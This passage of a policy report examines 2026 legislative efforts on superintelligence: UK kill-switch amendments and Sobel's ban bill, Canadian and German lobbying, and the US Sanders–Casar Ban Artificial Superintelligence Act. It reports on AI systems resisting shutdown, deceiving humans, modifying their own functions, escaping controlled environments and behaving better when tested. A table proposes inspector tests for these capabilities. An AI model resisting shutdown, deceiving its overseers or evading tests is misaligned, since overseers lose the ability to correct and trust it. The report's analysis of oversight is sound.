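4. Before reopening, the data centre has to reduce the risk and set up monitoring.

A minister could use the off-switch in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) even if nobody had lost control of an AI system. The amendment covers harm that an AI system causes by "autonomous or non-autonomous means", so harm caused by a hacker whose AI did exactly as he asked could trigger the power.

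The clause is mainly about security, partly because an amendment has to fit the subject of the bill it would change. Sobel spoke more freely to the press. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, he told The Telegraph that superintelligence "operating beyond human control" could do as much harm as a nuclear strike.

On 3 June, Parliament's website still listed the amendment as undecided. The Commons finished its work on the bill on 16 June. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) says that MPs voted on three amendments that day and gives the result for one about reliance on foreign technology, which they rejected by 255 votes to 77. Sobel's clause evidently didn't get into the bill, because Clement-Jones proposed much the same powers again in the Lords.

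He made that proposal in September, after the attack on Hugging Face. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, he called the powers a "vital safety net" against a "runaway system". In the same article, the head of a British cloud company welcomed the powers but thought Britain's dependence on foreign technology firms was the larger problem, because it gave those firms and their governments a kill switch over British infrastructure.

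The British government rejected the proposal. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the Cabinet Office said that Britain can't "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing a system elsewhere. Shutting a data centre in Britain would still stop a dangerous model running there, though not one in Virginia, and the proposal's supporters had called it a last resort.

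### A bill about security

Sobel made a much more ambitious proposal on 8 September 2026, when he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. It would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain. It would also require the government to monitor and restrict "precursors" (resources that could help somebody to build it) and to press for a worldwide ban.

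ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. This is close to a definition of loss of control by those authorities. Unlike the definition in ControlAI's Canadian statement, it doesn't require the system to act autonomously, so a completely obedient AI would count if it were powerful enough. In the bill's opening lines, the word "control" refers to the "monitoring and control powers" that the law would create.

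People outside Parliament described the same bill differently. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* put extinction in the headline and defined superintelligence as swarms of AI systems that "no human can control". Perrigo's TIME article *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported growing fears of systems "escaping human control". Stuart Russell raised both extinction and loss of control at an event in Westminster the day before Sobel introduced the bill. According to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, he said that if development continued without regulation, the best realistic outcome was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and the worse one was that humanity would permanently lose control and have no say in whether it survived.

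Campaigners may have framed the bill around security because governments already have ministers, agencies and laws for dealing with security threats. That is an inference, but several of ControlAI's supporters make the connection themselves. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, the former defence secretary Lord Browne writes that a superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. He mentions extinction several times, and argues that Britain can have "true AI sovereignty" only if humanity stays in control of AI. Ministers often say they want sovereignty in AI, so this is a clever way to put the case to them.

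### How far the bill got

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that lets an MP outside the government make a short speech arguing for a new law. Such bills can attract attention, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the group included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, who once led the civil service. The lawmakers also wanted Burnham to seek an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. In their letter, they called superintelligence a "national and international security threat".

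Fewer people signed the letter than ControlAI's statement, but its demand was much stronger. Its signatories supported a ban that the government opposed, whereas those who signed the statement wanted binding regulation, which Labour had already promised. The two totals also cover different groups, because the letter was for MPs and peers. If all of the letter's signatories had also signed the statement, about three-quarters of the statement's Westminster supporters would have gone on to support the stronger demand. Some may not have signed the statement, in which case the share would be lower.

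The British government told reporters that the bill was not the right approach. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, wrote that the government was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security.

The British government tabled its own amendment to the cyber security bill on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the change would help the government understand how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes what appears to be the same clause as giving ministers broad freedom to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

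This was a big change from January, when ministers had relied on existing regulators and voluntary tests. It was still much less than ControlAI wanted, since a government can inspect a company and still let it build superintelligence. Campaigners may have contributed to the change. But by October the government had also seen OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems break into other organisations, which would probably have worried ministers even without any lobbying.

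Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on its contents, on 13 November 2026. The press seems not to have reported any result, and without government support the bill had little chance of getting further.

### Canada and Germany

In Canada, one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. This led to several parliamentary hearings on the risks of superintelligence, according to an assessment by lgonza and a co-author. The assessment doesn't include which committees held the hearings or what they concluded. A hearing lets lawmakers question witnesses and puts the subject on the public record, but it doesn't commit anyone to a policy.

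The statement for ControlAI's new Canadian campaign warns of extinction and calls for an international ban, a stronger demand than the British statement makes. In early June 2026, ControlAI listed 13 supporters: nine members of the House of Commons and four senators. They included Liberals, Conservatives and two former cabinet ministers, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault.

The count of thirteen is probably too low, because one of the supporters, Martin Champoux, signed on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, a party with more than 20 seats. His signature suggests that a party can adopt the demand as a group, which hadn't happened in Britain, but it doesn't show that each of his colleagues had considered the question.

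Dividing the 13 supporters by the 100 lawmakers is not a fair way to judge whether Canadians are harder to persuade than the British, because the campaign had only just begun and its text included a call for a ban. Some politicians were still willing to sign a text that combines extinction, national security and escape from human oversight. No Canadian bill seems to have followed.

German lawmakers seem to have responded even less. ControlAI has begun briefing them and has published a German version of its demand for a ban, but these efforts don't seem to have led to a list of German signatories, a debate in the federal parliament or a draft law so far.

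## How have the US Congress and White House responded?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the American counterpart to Alex Sobel's bill. Its sponsors are Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Congress hasn't passed it, and President Trump has promised to "encourage" superintelligence.

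Sanders announced the bill on 3 September. His office's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls it "forthcoming legislation". According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Sanders introduced S. 5493 in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House a day later. The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence in the three weeks between the announcement and the introduction. MeriTalk and the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) both give the date of the announcement as the date of introduction.

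### From a slogan to a definition

The sponsors say they want to stop "AI oligarchs" from building "machines humans cannot control". A court would struggle to apply that phrase, so the bill has to define such machines differently. The first column below follows *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar. The second follows their later press release, republished by Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A system counts as superintelligence if it meets either test.

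| Test | 3 September | 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so | Exceeds human cognitive performance across "most domains" |
| Power | Could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government | Could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

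The first version of the ability test was so broad that it came close to describing artificial general intelligence (AGI). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the announcement, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said Astra might qualify as AGI. The ban could therefore have covered a product already on sale. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill itself uses the narrower test, under which a system must beat people in most domains or tasks.

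The revised power test drops the word "undermining", which could have covered a great deal, and adds "destroy". The publicity changed in a similar way. The September 3 release mentions control of AI seven times, and the later one three times. Only the later release calls AI an existential threat, quoting Sanders as saying that "AI is an existential threat to humanity".

Neither version of the definition mentions control. An AI that outperformed people in most domains would be illegal even if it obeyed every order, while a much weaker AI that humans couldn't switch off would not count as superintelligence.

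It makes sense to define superintelligence by ability, which examiners can measure more easily than obedience. But the definition also has to specify which humans to compare a system with, because a system might know more chemistry than the average voter and less than a chemist. The Future of Life Institute's statement addresses this by requiring superintelligence to outperform all humans, while the sponsors' summaries refer only to "human" performance. The phrase "most domains" also requires a list of domains, and whether a system qualifies could depend on whether the list counts mathematics as one subject or several.

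### What could an inspector test?

The power test is harder to apply because no inspector could safely wait for a system to meet it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty avoids this problem by limiting computation.

Sanders and Casar's bill would also limit computation, and it lists signs that a system may be approaching superintelligence. The bill calls these "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). They include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. The sponsors' press releases also list subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks as dangerous capabilities.

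These properties are the closest the bill comes to turning "cannot control" into something an inspector could check. The tests in this table are suggestions and don't come from the bill:

| Property | Possible test | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Subverting shutdown commands | Order the system to stop in the middle of a task and see whether it interferes | It may behave better when it detects a test |
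| Deceiving humans | Give it a reason to hide something, then compare its answers with a record of what it did | Almost any chatbot can lie if a user asks it to |
| Modifying its own functions | Put it in a sealed environment with a copy of its own software | A harmless coding assistant may be able to edit that software too |
| Helping to design weapons | See whether people with the system get further than people without it | The test itself can produce dangerous knowledge |
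| Destroying or disempowering humanity | None that would be safe | Inspectors have to infer it from other abilities |

The wording of the second and third properties greatly affects which systems the law would cover. A ban on the mere ability to deceive humans could apply to most chatbots on the market, since any chatbot that can play the murderer in a party game has that ability. Prohibiting only systems that deceive people without being asked would cover far fewer, but inspectors would have to show how a system tends to behave, which is much harder than showing what it can do.

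Descriptions of the bill also differ on what happens when a system fails a test. According to the September 3 release, the bill would ban systems with abilities "like subverting shutdown commands". In the summary from the same day and the later release, the new department would instead supervise the removal of such abilities. A developer whose model resisted shutdown would lose the model under a ban but could try to repair it under supervised removal. Journalists also describe the precursors differently. Roll Call refers to a ban on systems that show them, whereas Stan calls a system's ability to change its own functions a warning sign to watch for.

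ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* accidentally reversed the policy's meaning by omitting the word "subverting", so its list of risky capabilities for the department to eliminate includes "shutdown commands".

### A pause measured in operations

The bill defines the pause much more precisely. It would apply to any AI system whose training takes at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold the head of the new department would adjust every year. During the pause, according to The Standard, companies couldn't train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any they hadn't yet released. Models already on the market could apparently stay there. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and he was enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs.

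PauseAI proposed this threshold in 2024, and it lies between the draft treaty's limit and the one in Anthony Aguirre's essay. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 processors, which cost roughly $31 million in 2025, would reach it in just under four months at full speed. In practice they would take longer, but companies much smaller than Google could still reach it.

An inspector can count operations without deciding what intelligence is, and a company can calculate the total before it starts training. But the number doesn't directly measure control. A company could stop at 9 × 10^24 operations and still have a dangerous model, especially as training methods improve. The annual adjustment is presumably meant to deal with this.

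The ban on fine-tuning could also make safety problems harder to fix. Suppose a company discovers during the pause that its chatbot gives useful advice to bomb-makers. Developers often correct such problems with a little extra training. If the rule applied as strictly as The Standard describes it, the company would instead have to add a filter around the model or withdraw it.

Stan reports that the pause would begin immediately and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. These conditions concern the government's readiness and don't require scientists to agree that anything is safe. A president who wanted to end the pause early could fill the posts quickly and approve undemanding rules, while one who opposed AI could prolong it by leaving a few posts vacant.

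### Charters, approvals and prison

After the pause, the Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the companies, with advice from a board of experts. Combining the accounts by Stan, Roll Call, the sponsors and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, a company that wanted to build an advanced system would go through roughly these steps:

1. It obtains a charter, which is a licence to build or sell advanced AI.
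2. It sends the department a plan before development begins.
3. The department monitors the system for dangerous capabilities and supervises their removal.
4. The department decides whether the company may release the system to the public.
5. If the system later looks dangerous, the department can order the company to disconnect it from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative.

The last step resembles the emergency powers that Sobel proposed for Britain. Casar defended the whole arrangement by comparing AI with other industries, as ControlAI does. He said AI is less regulated than the average food truck, and that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's own risk tolerance.

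The department would also "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". This would be difficult, because a superintelligence, under the bill's second test, could overthrow the government. The power would be useful mainly if officials found the system early or if it did not resist.

According to The Standard, people who recklessly broke certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could be barred from the AI industry for ten years. Tom's Guide adds that the prison sentences would apply to certain company decision-makers and to individuals who don't work for a company. The sponsors say these sentences are similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could lose intellectual property and other assets, and could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that forces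 a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

With penalties like these, developers would need to know in advance what is illegal. They can predict whether a training run will pass 10^25 operations, but they can't reliably predict whether the resulting model will outperform people in 45% of domains or 55%. A prosecutor might therefore struggle to prove that an engineer had been reckless about crossing the legal threshold. Perhaps the best argument for the precursors is that they would give developers an earlier warning.

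### Why permanent?

The pause would end when its conditions were met, but the ban on superintelligence has no end date. The prohibition proposed in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement would end once scientists and the public were satisfied.

Sanders had earlier used the institute's language. In March 2026 he introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a law with adequate safeguards. A draft of the bill (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) quoted the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement, including the statement's two conditions. Six months later Sanders proposed a ban with no conditions.

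If engineers found a way in 2040 to guarantee that people could always shut down a superintelligence, and nearly every expert accepted the proof, the 2025 statement would allow developers to build one once the public agreed. They could still go to prison under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

A later Congress could repeal a permanent ban like any other law, so the practical difference between a permanent and a conditional ban is who decides when it ends. A conditional ban needs somebody to judge whether scientists have reached a consensus, and the 2025 statement doesn't name anybody. With a permanent ban, the people who want superintelligence have to win a vote in Congress and persuade the president to sign. That is clearer, and it avoids Dean Ball's complaint about the word "until".

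A conditional ban has one advantage for people worried about losing control. It gives companies a reason to pay for research on controlling superintelligence, because success would allow them to build it. But the ban also gives them a reason to announce success too early. A permanent ban weakens both incentives.

The bill matches the view of the 30% who answered "never" in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll. Many of the 34% who preferred a conditional ban might accept it as the closest available option.

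### Who supports the bill, and who only shares the worry?

The bill's known sponsors are on the left. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, introduced it with Casar and other members. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban on superintelligence. The Associated Press thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, where members had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

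Several employees of AI companies endorsed it. In a statement shared with the Associated Press, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, argued that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that people shouldn't gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, expected the current path to end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". These supporters evidently don't need the danger described in the milder language of control.

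Some conservatives share the worry. Steve Bannon, who signed the 2025 statement, attended the same AI conference as Sanders in September. Both men also oppose data centres, which worry many voters for other reasons. In a recent poll that the Associated Press helped run, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. But Bannon holds no office, and attending a conference with Sanders doesn't mean he endorses Sanders's bill.

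In September 2025 the senators Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to the Energy Department for testing and approval before release. According to Reason (2025), the department would collect data on the likelihood of incidents including loss-of-control scenarios, threats to critical infrastructure and damage to civil liberties or the labour market.

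Hawley and Blumenthal's bill mentions control, which Sanders and Casar left out of their definition. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the programme would assess systems that can work on their own for long periods, match or exceed people across most domains, and potentially modify themselves "to circumvent human control". The bill would have officials study superintelligence but would not ban it.

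Reason, a libertarian magazine, called even this "ominous" because the programme would recommend ways to deal with potentially superintelligent AI, possibly including nationalisation. Taking over an AI company would give the government more control over the company, but might not make its AI systems any easier to control.

Other members of Congress want more moderate measures. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte, working with the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act*, which includes a section on governing the most advanced AI. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight. According to ExecutiveGov, they cited AI agents that had escaped controlled environments. These escapes have given Republicans and Democrats a shared reason to act, but the two parties haven't agreed on a ban.

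Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that works on the same danger, also had reservations. He said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but he wanted a "more measured approach". He had earlier called on Trump and President Xi of China to negotiate an enforceable and verifiable agreement on AI.

### The Reagan precedent

The main argument against the bill is that China would carry on while the United States stopped. Trump made it at the United Nations in September, when he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that America was well ahead. A related objection is that strict rules would hold back American innovation. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement.

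The bill would make it US policy to seek such an agreement. The new department would work with the State Department towards a worldwide ban, and the government could use export controls in the meantime. Sanders told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", had been smart enough to negotiate a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and that "we can do that again now".

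Reagan is a good example to use with Republicans, and his treaty shows that bitter rivals can agree to give up weapons. But the treaty is a weaker precedent for the pause, because Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to destroy their missiles together, whereas the bill would stop American companies immediately and then look for a partner. If the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is right that the American lead is only about six months, that lead could be gone before the new department hires its staff and writes its rules.

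Sanders might answer that a shorter lead is worth accepting if superintelligence would escape everybody's control. That only partly answers the objection, because the pause also covers systems well short of superintelligence that could still be useful to an army. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked only for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

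### Trump renames AI

On 22 September, the day before Sanders introduced the bill, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He added, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." He also rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, using "control" for something foreigners might gain, whereas campaigners use it for something people are about to lose.

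It isn't clear that Trump meant to encourage AI that outperforms all humans. In the same speech, he said that government documents would now say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. Common Dreams concluded that he didn't know "superintelligence" had a specific meaning. If so, he was promising to encourage AI in general. Casar took the promise literally and complained that experts were warning of countless deaths while Trump "says he wants to encourage it".

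The new name could still cause trouble for campaigners. If the White House calls every chatbot super intelligence, a bill to ban superintelligence would sound like a bill to ban chatbots. Its sponsors would first have to explain what they don't want to ban, which would weaken the slogan.

Trump's policy is less hands-off than his speech. According to The Standard, Executive Order 14409 rejects "overly burdensome" regulation and rules out compulsory licences for new models, but includes measures against national security risks. In June he created a voluntary process for companies to share their most advanced models with the government before release. He also announced plans for an AI Force and an official to lead federal AI policy.

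On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, Forbes and NDTV Profit reported. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

"Internal controls" are procedures that a company uses to check its own work, so the accord is about companies controlling themselves. It could be useful, since an auditor might spot a model that ignores shutdown commands before anyone else does. But the company could carry on despite the auditor's findings. The Sanders and Casar bill would let officials block the model's release, and someone who released it anyway might go to prison.

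### "Day 1"

The sponsors wanted the bill to be a top priority for Democrats if the party regained the House and Senate in the November elections. Sanders also had the next presidential race in mind. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). He warned that supporters would have to overcome a campaign finance system in which AI companies were spending tens of millions of dollars.

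The bill was still in committee in early November. The Senate version is with the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version is with the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform.

Ansari has since tried to revive interest in it. She wrote on X that the "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1" should be a pause on advanced AI development, a ban on superintelligence and regulation of "this out of control industry". Here "out of control" describes the industry, so a voter who has never worried about AI disobeying people could still agree.

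Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will need to reintroduce them under new numbers. Each bill will then need a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Trump could still veto it, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats can't reach two-thirds without many Republicans, and the Republicans who worry about losing control of AI have so far asked for tests and inspections.
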